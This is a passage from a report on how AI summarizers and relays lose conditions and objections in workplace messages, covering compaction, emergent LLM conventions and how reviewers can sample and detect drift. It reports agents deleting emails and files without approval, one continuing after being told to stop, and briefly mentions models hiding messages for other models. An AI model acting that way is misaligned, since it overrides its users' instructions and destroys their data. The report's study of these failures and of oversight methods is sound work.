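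The drop depended on the Evaluator's task. On another 500 claims, the distance stayed the same when the Evaluator passed the report on unchanged, fell by 16.6% when it wrote a critical assessment, and fell by 28.3% when it wrote a balanced one. When the Evaluator looked for reasons to believe the claims, the distance grew by 45%. But the Decider then rated most claims toward the true end of the scale, so a greater distance between the groups doesn't guarantee fair decisions.

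These distances are weak evidence that meaning was lost, because embeddings also reflect wording and Fernandez did not control for length or style. The measure also depends on sample size. With 50 claims, lightly processed texts were about 0.43 apart, compared with about 0.15 for the 500 original claims. The results for movie reviews and emergency cases, with 50 examples each, are therefore hard to compare with the 10.3%. An earlier version of the paper reported 41.7% for fact-checking because it used Italian instructions with English texts. The narrow range of the Decider's ratings is more convincing, but nobody has tested whether the same thing happens to safety restrictions.

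### Evidence from deployed agents

The closest field evidence comes from agents that summarize their own work. When a session grows too long for a model's input, the agent replaces it with a summary and continues from that summary, a step called *compaction*. The agent is then in much the same position as an executor that sees only a handoff.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. An AI judge checked whether 269 of the users' requirements and restrictions appeared in the next summary. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but an instruction such as "don't touch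 the payment code" may appear only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues did not measure how often the agents then broke the omitted rules.

At least one user, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, has reported such a case. She asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before doing anything, but it began deleting emails. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote, in a post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The lost instruction can't be the whole explanation, because screenshots show the agent carrying on after Yue had told it several times to stop. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1542*, also relies on Yue's account.

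Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a simulated inbox and an open OpenAI model. The agent never deleted anything without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but it made unapproved deletions in 30 of the 100 afterward. The summary omitted the instruction to get approval in 75 sessions, and the agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the total from 30 sessions to 13.

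In another well-known incident, in July 2026, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted most of the files in an investor's home directory during a cleanup task. Xu and colleagues present this as a case of authorization getting lost in delegation, but it is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because even a perfectly worded restriction in the handoff might not have prevented the deletion. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026), such deletions most commonly happened when the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the home directory by mistake. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* likewise describes a subagent that reportedly got the directory's path wrong.

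## Conventions that could form between AI intermediaries

AI systems that exchange messages every day could come to depend on each other's ways of writing. Suppose the AI writer at the pump manufacturer adds "standard checks apply" to every email about an order with an open condition, and the assistant that compiles the weekly report lists those orders as "on hold". The report reflects the condition, although a manager who reads the email would probably take the phrase for boilerplate. If the company switches to another assistant, the new one may also treat the phrase as boilerplate, and the order could ship with the condition still open.

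### What makes a habit a convention

The standard definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regular way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention if

- everyone conforms to it
- everyone expects everyone else to conform
- everyone has about the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions
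- everyone prefers that all conform, as long as at least all but one do
- everyone would prefer that all follow some incompatible alternative, if at least all but one followed that instead

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is a convention, unlike eating, because a driver has a reason to keep right only if others do, while people would eat regardless of what others did.

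An AI writer and an AI summarizer face the same kind of problem as two drivers. In this invented case, the summarizer has room to check only one place for conditions:

| | Summarizer checks the first line | Summarizer checks the "Conditions" section |
|---|---|---|
| Writer uses the first line | Condition arrives | Condition is lost |
| Writer uses the "Conditions" section | Condition is lost | Condition arrives |

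Either place works if both systems use it.

Lewis's definition fits language models awkwardly, since it is unclear whether a summarizer expects or prefers anything. Philosophers have also criticized it as too demanding for people. Tyler Burge, for example, argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. For someone who runs a chain, the useful part of the definition is that each side's habit depends on the other's. Similar training, or senders who write to suit the summarizer, can produce emails that look just the same:

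| Why conditions appear under a "Conditions" heading | If the summarizer stopped checking there |
|---|---|
| Shared habit: training made both models favor such headings | The writer would carry on as before |
| Adaptation: senders noticed that summaries keep what is under the heading | Senders would change once they noticed |
| Convention: writer and summarizer each keep to the heading because of how the other has behaved | The writer would lose its reason to use the heading |

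### A taste that models share

Models can have matching habits without ever having exchanged a message. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and each pair appeared in both orders. People made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version:

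| Description of | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap was smaller for products and papers, and disappeared for films, when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of description. The film comparison is also less reliable than the others because the models wrote their plot summaries from the title and year alone, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

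The design also shows whether a model favors its own writing in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the results with the formula

share choosing the AI text = average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + γ,

where γ applies only when a model judges its own text. Pooled over the three kinds of description, γ was 1.9 percentage points. There are 120 ways to pair the five writers with the five choosers, and 17 of them gave a γ at least that large, so chance could easily explain it. The data would very probably have revealed a γ of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, which looks like a shared taste. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this as a competing interest, but the data are public.

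Hiring may be different. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those by people or other models, even when the quality was comparable. The reported bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%. A general preference for AI prose could explain that bias, but not why models preferred their own résumés to those by other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, the published version by Xu, Li and Jiang, notes that applicants and employers increasingly both use AI, as senders and readers of email now do.

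These choices are not a convention, because each model made them alone. Still, an office assistant that decides which emails to show a manager first may favor polished ones over an engineer's blunt note. Laurito and colleagues tested how models choose between texts, not how they summarize them, so it is unknown whether summarizers also keep more of the content of AI-written emails.

### Writing for a machine reader

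People have been adapting their writing to software for years. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Many of these downloads feed programs that help investors decide what to buy.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied how companies responded to machine readers. They estimated each company's machine readership from automated downloads and from the share of its stock held by investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used less language that software scores as negative.

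Companies that do well might attract more machine readers and also have less bad news, so the correlation alone proves little. Cao and colleagues therefore looked at two dates when the software's standards changed. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial texts, and in 2018 the language model BERT became available. Their findings for both dates support the view that machine readership caused the drop in measured negativity. They also report that the effect was stronger for companies with more to gain from a positive tone, such as those that needed outside financing, or less to lose, such as those with a lower risk of lawsuits.

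A company can avoid the words that a program counts as negative and still disclose the same facts. It might write "net income was −$3 million" where it used to write "we made a loss". The program would then score the filing as more positive, although the loss is the same.

Consultants now recommend something similar for communication inside companies. *Writing internal comms for AI*, a Comms With AI interview with two founders of the consultancy Signal Intent, recommends writing policy pages and other key documents "for the summariser first", since most colleagues will meet them through a summary. The article cites a May 2026 survey of 1,000 professionals in the UK and US by Fresh, part of the IT company Advania. The survey found that 88% of employees use AI to summarize workplace communications and that 95% trust the summaries to catch the key points. Signal Intent sells help with this kind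 of writing, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The advice is sensible because a condition in the first sentence is more likely to reach a reader whose summaries draw mostly on the first half of each email, and it also helps people who read the original. But a sender who knows what the summarizer keeps can also push a minor request to the top. Colleagues who don't know how to do this will be at a disadvantage, and if everyone starts labeling requests "BINDING CONDITION", readers will no longer learn anything from the label.

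This adaptation is one-sided as long as the summarizer stays the same. It becomes a convention in Lewis's sense if the summarizer, or the administrator who writes its instructions, starts to rely on senders putting conditions in a certain place.

### Agreement in the naming game

The clearest evidence that language models can form conventions without outside direction comes from Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They used the *naming game*, in which players try to match each other's choice of name:

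1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent's next prompt lists its last five rounds, including both players' choices and the points.

The prompt describes a two-player game and mentions no larger group, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to seek general agreement.

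Every population nevertheless settled on a single letter. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within 15 rounds, with the length of a round scaled to population size. Llama 2, the oldest of the four models tested, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a comparable speed, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

In a version with only two letters, an agent that had just matched its partner almost always repeated its letter (99.4% of the time for Llama 3.1), and one that had not matched almost always switched (97.3%). With ten letters, several were about equally popular at first. Once one got slightly ahead, agents encountered it more often, matched on it more often and repeated it, until the others disappeared.

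### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good. Part of the reason is that individual agents can have favorites. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with "A". But a bias also appeared in populations whose agents had no measurable preference at the start.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M:

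| What the agent had seen | Chose Q | Chose M |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 49% | 51% |
| It played Q against M, then M against Q | 45% | 55% |
| It played M against Q, then Q against M | 15% | 85% |

The last two rows show the same history with M and Q swapped. Agents favored M in both, and very strongly in one, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen M in one case as often as Q in the other. Across all histories, 56% of agents chose M in the third round. Agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which reinforced its lead.

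Someone who tested one agent with an empty memory would have found no preference. Similarly, a vendor that tests a summarizer on separate emails might not learn how it behaves after weeks of exchanges with one AI writer.

### How a minority overturns a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations in which every agent played the same letter, and added agents that always played the other. With enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold is about 25% of the group.

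For the models, the share of committed agents needed to displace a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. A letter that usually won from a fresh start was harder to displace. The 2% is for Llama 3 and amounts to one agent in a population of 48, where each agent remembered only three rounds. The 67% is for Llama 2 and is a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

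If office systems behaved like this, a few accounts that always phrased things a certain way could change how all the others write. This could happen by accident, when one department installs a different assistant, or an attacker could do it deliberately.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make two objections. First, the simulation's code has agents keep the last word they matched on, so it is trivial that they choose it again. Second, the models' training data includes descriptions of coordination games, so the models may be reproducing the known result. When Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same word as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing.

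Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models were describing a game with one partner. When they asked several models directly, every answer said there were two players. If each pair stuck to its first matching letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. Prior knowledge also doesn't explain why M beats Q, or why agents abandon a convention that has worked in every round they remember.

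The reply is convincing about the bias and the minorities, but less so about agreement, since a model that has learned to repeat what worked already has much of what it needs to reach agreement. This hardly matters for an office, because a convention would cause the same trouble even if models had learned from textbooks how to form one.

The differences from office work matter more. The agents received points for matching and saw a record of past rounds, while an ordinary summarizer isn't scored and has no memory of earlier emails. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and the letters had no meaning to lose.

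### Models that do not shorten their language

People who talk to each other regularly start to abbreviate. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gives the example of a patient who at first describes a medicine by its purpose and its small blue bottle, and a week later just asks a nurse for the "back meds". Hua and Artzi tested whether models also abbreviate, using a game where a speaker describes one of four similar pictures and a listener picks it out. Each picture comes up six times, and people's descriptions get shorter every time while keeping some of the same words.

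None of the five models tested did this without being told to. Descriptions by GPT-4, Gemini and Claude grew longer, and two smaller models mostly repeated themselves. When told to be brief, the three stronger models shortened their messages but kept introducing new words, which makes a message harder to recognize. They came close to human behavior only when told to shorten their earlier messages and reuse the same words. GPT-4 did much better as a listener, and its accuracy improved over the game about as much as people's did. Models of that generation were therefore better at following a partner's shorthand than at creating their own.

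In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) later trained language models on examples of people developing such shorthand, and the models became significantly better at it in two tests. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) rewarded models both for being understood and for using fewer words. Messages became up to 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 15%, and neither reward was enough alone.

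Studies from 2026 also suggest that pressure to be brief affects which conventions form. In an emergency-response scenario on *GlossoGen* (2026), a platform for studying how agents' language changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with a limited communication budget developed a new way of writing. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), a program selected compact notations by how many correct answers they produced per token (a word or piece of a word), regardless of whether people could read the notations. The successful ones dropped narrative text and kept short operators and tags, such as markers for subgoals.

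Without such selection, language may hardly change. *SCARCE* (2026) followed coding agents that negotiated with each other over long periods. Their behavior drifted, but their phrasing stayed much the same, apart from a steady increase in institutional language in two of the models. The study measured phrasing in the agents' private reasoning, though, and their messages may have changed more.

### What conventions could do to office messages

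None of these studies observed a convention forming in the messages of a real office. Cao and colleagues provide field evidence, but it shows companies adapting to machine readers. Conventions could plausibly become a problem between AI writers and summarizers in email, but they are not yet known to be one.

A convention can form between AI intermediaries only if something carries over from one exchange to the next. That could happen if an assistant has a lasting memory, if an administrator edits the instructions whenever a summary goes wrong, or if a vendor trains new models on which earlier messages got the desired response. Long agent workflows add pressure to be brief, because companies usually pay by the token.

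AI intermediaries could develop stock phrases, such as "Standard checks apply", that are meaningful to the next model but not to a person. They could also settle on a set of standard sections and ignore anything outside them. If every AI-written email has "Status", "Dates" and "Actions", a summarizer may come to rely on those three and miss a clear request that an engineer types below them, such as "please don't give the customer a date yet". An engineer who let the AI writer handle the whole email would fare better, as long as the format had a section for objections. Models could also, in principle, hide information in ordinary-looking text for other models to decode.

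### The replacement test

A company can check whether its emails depend on a particular summarizer by replacing it with one from another developer. If the emails are clear, the replacement should recover about as many elements as the usual one did.

The test needs a sample of AI-written emails and a list of the elements in each source message. It also needs a plain version of each email, in which someone states the same elements in simple sentences. All the summarizers should have the same length limit and see the same text, without the rest of the thread. These results are invented:

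| Summarizer | Elements kept, AI-written emails | Elements kept, plain versions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual one | 80% | 78% |
| Same model, without its memory and custom instructions | 79% | 78% |
| Another developer's model | 62% | 70% |

The replacement keeps a smaller share of the elements than the usual summarizer does, by 18 points for the AI-written emails and 8 points for the plain versions. It is probably a weaker summarizer in general, which would account for 8 of the 18 points. The other 10 are related to how the AI writer writes. But the usual model loses only 1 point without its memory and instructions, so past exchanges explain little of this. The likelier cause is that the AI writer and the usual summarizer had similar training, especially if one company made both. A convention would be a better explanation if the second row had shown 69% for the AI-written emails, although custom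 instructions that happen to suit the format could have the same effect.

Familiarity between related models can affect results. Żatuchin cites a study by Awuni and colleagues in which models rated answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though no model rated its own answers. That study tested judging, so the effect on summaries may be larger or smaller. A model's summaries also vary from one run to the next, so each summarizer should process every email several times. Results for conditions and objections should be reported separately from the average, since a convention might affect only those.

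If recovery doesn't fall, the other developer's model may have the same habits. Żatuchin also cites work by Wu and colleagues on which web pages AI search engines prefer, which found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules. A few people who haven't seen the source messages should therefore read the same emails and list the conditions they find. If both summarizers report a condition that most of these readers missed, models can understand wording that most people don't.

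## Whether people who sample the traffic can detect drift

The replacement test starts from a list of what each source message contained. Someone who reads only the summaries has no such list and can only judge whether a text seems complete.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested what readers notice in that position. For each of their five studies, they recruited about 200 people online. Some read the original texts, and the others read versions that had gone through 100 relays and a final rewrite for a human reader. People who read the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly. Those who read the relayed version answered 42% correctly, but that average hides a sharp split:

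| Question about the library article | Correct after the relays |
|---|---|
| What share of residents support the project? | 88% |
| How much will the city invest? | 78% |
| How many jobs will the project create? | 2% |
| Who called the timeline unrealistic? | 1% |

The relayed article gives neither the number of jobs nor the dissenting councillor's name, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The 1% is also far worse than guessing. The published question offers three names, including the mayor's, and the only person the relayed article names is the mayor. Most readers probably chose the mayor and so attributed the objection to someone who planned to approve the project.

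Readers did notice that something was missing. They rated the relayed article lower than the original on whether it gave them enough information (2.86 versus 3.49 on a 7-point scale). They also rated the relayed texts on contested issues as less balanced, with scores falling from 5.90 to 4.85 for the text about personal data and from 6.46 to 4.46 for the one about the campus speaker. The campus text had shrunk to two sentences about a "four-pillar framework", so its lack of arguments was obvious.

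The relays made readers trust the texts about artificial sweeteners more. Credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a heavily hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a very assertive one. This may be partly because the originals were deliberately extreme, with phrases such as "irrefutable fact", and the relays removed wording that would put most people off. An ordinary scientific paragraph might gain less credibility.

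These are differences between groups, and no reader had to decide whether a text was damaged. Given the effect size for the personal data text, a random reader of the relayed version would give a lower fairness rating than a random reader of the original an estimated 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. A manager with one summary has no second rating to compare it with, and would expect a short summary to lack detail. Reviewers therefore need to see the source message and the output side by side.

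### What reviewers miss with both texts

People miss errors even when they have the source. *StorySumm* (Subbiah et al., 2024) found that several people could approve a summary of a short story and overlook an error that was obvious once someone pointed it out.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for such errors in four collections of summaries that people had labeled as faithful to the source or not. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five AI models checked each sentence separately. All five objected to the same 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had approved, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. Some of these were leftover website text, which wouldn't mislead many readers.

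The reviewers seem to have judged each summary by its overall impression. If one sentence in a three-sentence summary is false, the average score is 0.67 and the strict score is 0. In two of the collections, people's verdicts tracked the average score better than the strict score, whichever model had checked the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models. A review form should therefore ask for a verdict on each sentence or element before asking for one on the whole summary.

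Zhang and colleagues studied only unsupported statements. The most useful figure for omissions comes from a study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and about the same share of the omissions. So people, unlike AI judges, may not be especially bad at catching omissions.

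Human review can do much better on other material. *For the record*, a review article on AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks odd on the page, which helps the reviewer. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Reviewers disagree about what counts as an error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people who marked errors in the same summaries agreed on only a minority of the passages. Before reviewers start on real traffic, they should all mark the same 20 or 30 messages and discuss where their marks differ.

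Complaints from ordinary users are evidence that takes less work to collect, at least where the users know the subject. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports written feedback from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of it was positive, but the physicians often reported inaccuracies. One summary had changed a patient's "moderate" heart valve disease to "severe". A satisfaction score alone would not have shown these problems. A director who has never met the pump engineer can't give such feedback.

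### Models as judges of omissions

Current tests give little reason to rely on a model to read all the traffic. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested whether 13 models could judge the correctness of statements about Korean legal cases, including summaries of court decisions. Its main score, macro-F1, averages performance on the true and the false statements. GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 when the false statements contained invented material and 0.533 when they left out something essential. On omissions, the 13 models averaged 0.450, and the best scored 0.614. Guessing would score about 0.5 if true and false statements were equally common. The models could write only 64 tokens, so they had little room to check anything step by step.

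In one case, the Korean Supreme Court found a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that had the right conclusion but omitted the evidence about capacity and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. A reader who hadn't seen the court's judgment would have had no reason to doubt the summary either.

Karkehabadi and colleagues got a similar result with meeting summaries. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model eight times per summary whether anything was missing, and its combined answers scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

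The choice of model affects how well a judge detects omissions. In Fox and colleagues' test on clinical notes, a judge from the GPT family with a simple scoring prompt flagged 5% of the notes that had an omission and 6% of the sound ones. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 20% and 2%. The researchers could not turn reasoning off through Gemini's interface, which may explain part of the difference.

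Listing the facts first caught more omissions, but Fox and colleagues found two limits to this method. When a note mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere, the better of their two methods caught only 4 of 57 omissions. A checker could similarly miss the omission in an email summary that drops "do not ship until the hot test is repeated" but mentions "the repeat test" in passing. Cutoffs also don't carry over to new material. On the test notes, a score below 10 out of 10 was a useful warning because more than 90% of the sound notes got a 10. But only 56% of the real notes that an earlier audit had cleared got a 10, so the same rule would have raised a false alarm on nearly half of them.

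Detection also depends on how the judge's answers are combined. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts on all the facts into one score, they caught 8% of the notes with an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. When they used the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 21%, with the same share of false alarms (2%).

A model can even judge summaries more accurately than people when the questions are narrow enough. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators each answered three yes-or-no questions about summaries of 522 support cases. The questions were whether the summary covered the customer's issue, whether it captured what the support agent had promised, and whether it was true to the conversation. GPT-4o did better than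 the annotators on almost every metric when compared with an expert's answers, and it worked about 15 times faster. The first two questions name the element to look for, as a list of facts does.

A judge can cite a source without having checked it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked a model to review a table of facts from published documents. They had deliberately swapped two columns and, separately, the rows, which put wrong data in 40 cells. The model noticed neither swap and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries.

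Suppose a company uses Fox and colleagues' most sensitive method to check 10,000 messages, 200 of which are damaged. If the method works as well as it did on the test notes, where it caught 37% of the damaged notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones, it would flag about 74 damaged messages and 608 sound ones. Only 11% of the flagged messages would be damaged, but that is still more than five times the 2% rate in a random sample. At the reported price of 4.6 cents per note, the check would cost about $460. Lin and colleagues' detector costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Models are therefore affordable and useful for choosing which messages people should read, but the 9,318 unflagged messages would still include about 126 damaged ones.

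### How many messages to read

If a chain damages 2% of messages, the probability that a random sample of *n* messages includes at least one damaged message is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That probability reaches 95% at 149 messages.

The reviewer also has to recognize the damage. If reviewers recognize 40% of damaged messages, each check has only a 0.8% chance of revealing one (0.02 × 0.4), and the required number becomes

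*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.008) ≈ 373.

| Share of damaged messages that reviewers recognize | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 149 |
| 40% | 373 |
| One third | 448 |
| One quarter | 598 |

The last two rows correspond to the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study. The same correction applies when reviewers find no damage. If they check 149 messages, find nothing and never miss damage, the company can be 95% confident that less than 2% of messages are damaged. If they catch only 40% of damaged messages, the true rate could be as high as 5%.

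Adding a second reviewer reduces the number of messages needed but increases the total reading. If two people each recognize 40% of cases of drift, and their misses are unrelated, together they would recognize 64%. One person would need to read 373 messages. Two would need only 233, but both would have to read each one, for a total of 466 readings. Double reading makes sense when relevant messages are scarce.

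Objections are rare. If one message in 200 contains one, a random sample of 149 messages will include 0.75 objections on average, and 47% of such samples will include none. A company could check a sample this size every month for a year and learn almost nothing about how its chain handles objections.

The company should therefore sample objections separately. If the chain drops a quarter of them, a sample of 11 messages with objections has a 95% chance of including at least one loss. Reviewers who recognize only 40% of losses would need 29 messages for the same chance of noticing one. The company has to search the source messages for objections, because a summary that has lost one doesn't show that it existed. But a search for "I disagree" would miss the pump engineer's "I'd rather wait a week".

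Detecting a change takes more reading than finding one bad case. Suppose retention falls from 70% to 60% between two periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers need about 356 independent elements from each period.

Elements of the same message are not independent, since a summarizer with a tight limit may drop several at once. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is 0 if elements of the same message are no more alike than elements of different messages and 1 if they always share the same fate. With *m* elements per message, the required number grows by a factor of

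1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With ten elements per message and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so reviewers need 997 elements, or about 100 messages, per period. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% would take only about 26 messages per period.

These figures hold only if reviewers notice every missing element. If they noticed only 40% of them, retention of 70% would look like 88%, and retention of 60% would look like 84%. Reviewers would need about 330 messages per period to detect that 4-point difference. A reviewer who works through a list of elements should miss far fewer than one who reads for an overall impression, so making the list may save more time than it takes.

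*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 100 messages would take 7.5 hours and 373 would take about 28 hours.

### Random, targeted and planted messages

Of random samples, targeted samples and planted messages, only random samples directly show how often the chain damages real messages. Reviewers find more serious losses per hour of reading in a targeted sample, such as messages that contain objections or binding conditions, or that an AI judge has flagged. A planted message is an invented one whose elements the tester already knows.

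Reviewers can combine random and targeted results, but only if they weight each group by its share of all messages. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 messages contain an objection. Reviewers read all 50 and find 10 damaged, then read a random 100 of the others and find 1 damaged. Pooling the results gives 11 out of 150, or 7.3%. The correct estimate is 0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 1%, or about 1.1%.

Planted messages can test either the chain or the reviewers. To test the chain, someone sends an invented message, such as an order with a binding condition, and checks what comes out. The tester can send as many objections as the test needs and include made-up names and figures that a model couldn't guess. But the test shows only how the chain handles messages the tester thought of. It also needs separate accounts, so that the invented order doesn't reach anyone who could act on it, and an assistant may behave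 differently in an account with no history of real mail.

To test the reviewers, someone adds damaged summaries to the pile they are reading. If the reviewers find 20 of 50, their recognition rate is about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 54%. The number of checks needed in the example above is then between about 280 and 540.

It is hard to omit a fact convincingly. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place.

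Planted omissions should also be rare. In visual search experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for reading, a test that plants an omission in every third summary will make reviewers seem more reliable than they are on real traffic.

### Change over time and constant bias

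Factories have used *control charts* since the 1920s to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. A chart for a chain would plot weekly retention, with limits three standard errors above and below the normal level. If normal retention is 70% and reviewers check 100 messages of ten elements each week, with the same intraclass correlation of 0.2, the limits are about 63% and 77%. If retention drops to 60%, the first week's result has about an 85% chance of falling below the lower limit.

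Treating the 1,000 elements as independent would put the limits at about 66% and 74%. The chart would then raise a false alarm about every 14 weeks instead of about once every seven years, and people would probably start ignoring it.

A small lasting drop is harder to detect because, if retention settles at 67%, most weeks will stay within the limits. A cumulative sum chart adds up the weekly shortfalls, so a persistent loss of 3 points eventually becomes visible. As with estimates of retention, each kind of element needs its own chart. Each chart should also mark every change of model or instructions.

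However, control charts detect changes, and a chain can have drift in this report's sense without changing. If the summarizer has made delivery dates sound firmer since the company installed it, this month's messages will show the same bias as last month's, and the chart will be flat.

Finding a constant bias requires comparing outputs with their source messages and recording the direction of each change. A reviewer can judge which of two versions of a claim sounds more certain, with the versions unlabeled and in random order. If the chain has no bias, about half of the changed claims should sound more certain than the source. With 20 changed claims, 15 or more would shift in the same direction by chance only about 4% of the time. This test takes far fewer messages than measuring a change in retention, as long as the chain changes claims often enough.

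The source messages can also change. If engineers start using an AI writer, their emails may lack hedges before they reach the summarizer, which will then seem to lose fewer. Comparing the summaries with the engineers' own notes avoids this error. Running the same old messages through the chain every month also helps, because any lasting change in the results must come from the chain. Fresh messages are still necessary because the old ones will gradually stop resembling what people send.

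A judge can share the bias it is supposed to find. An AI judge with similar training to the summarizer's may treat the same details as unimportant, and reviewers who have read AI summaries for a year may have come to expect firm dates. Messages written before the company used AI provide an outside standard. Similarly, Lin and colleagues trained their detector on doctors' summaries that predate the wide use of language models. But a detector trained on those summaries also learns what the doctors habitually left out.

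### Reading other people's messages

Checking source messages means reading what colleagues wrote to each other, and the most useful messages to sample are objections and complaints. Employees who know that someone collects these may stop writing them down, so the check could reduce the dissent it was meant to protect.

The law also limits sampling. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer had monitored his private messages. The court said national courts should consider whether the employer had told employees about the monitoring in advance, how far it went, what justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. The rules differ between countries, so a company needs legal advice before it starts sampling.

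Planted messages avoid most of the privacy problem because they contain nobody's private words. An AI judge could also check real messages and report only totals, such as the share of objections that reached the summary, but someone would first have to measure how many losses the judge misses.

Senders can check how their own messages were summarized without anyone else reading the messages. The mail system could occasionally show the engineer the summary that the manager received and ask whether anything important is missing or wrong. The engineer knows what the message was meant to convey and which points mattered most. But the summary may draw on replies that the engineer isn't allowed to see, and people who have had an objection ignored may be more likely to answer than people whose message got through. Choosing the messages at random and recording how many senders respond would at least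 show how serious this bias could be.

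## Designing a chain that loses less

A company that finds its chain losing conditions or objections will probably start by rewording the summarizer's instructions, because that takes minutes. Changing what each system receives takes more work but tends to help more. This table runs from the largest change to the smallest:

| Change | Reading time | Confidentiality | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a relay | Rises, especially for long threads | Readers see details that the relay would have filtered out | Low: a setting or a house rule |
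| Summarize from the source | Same | Later summarizers need access to the source messages | Moderate: storage and permissions |
| Link claims to the source | Tens of seconds per check | Each reader needs permission to open the source | Moderate to high |
| Require certain fields | Rises a little | Objectors' names travel with the message | Someone has to fill in or confirm the fields |
| Adjust the prompt | Same | No change | Low, plus a new test whenever the model changes |

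### Remove a relay

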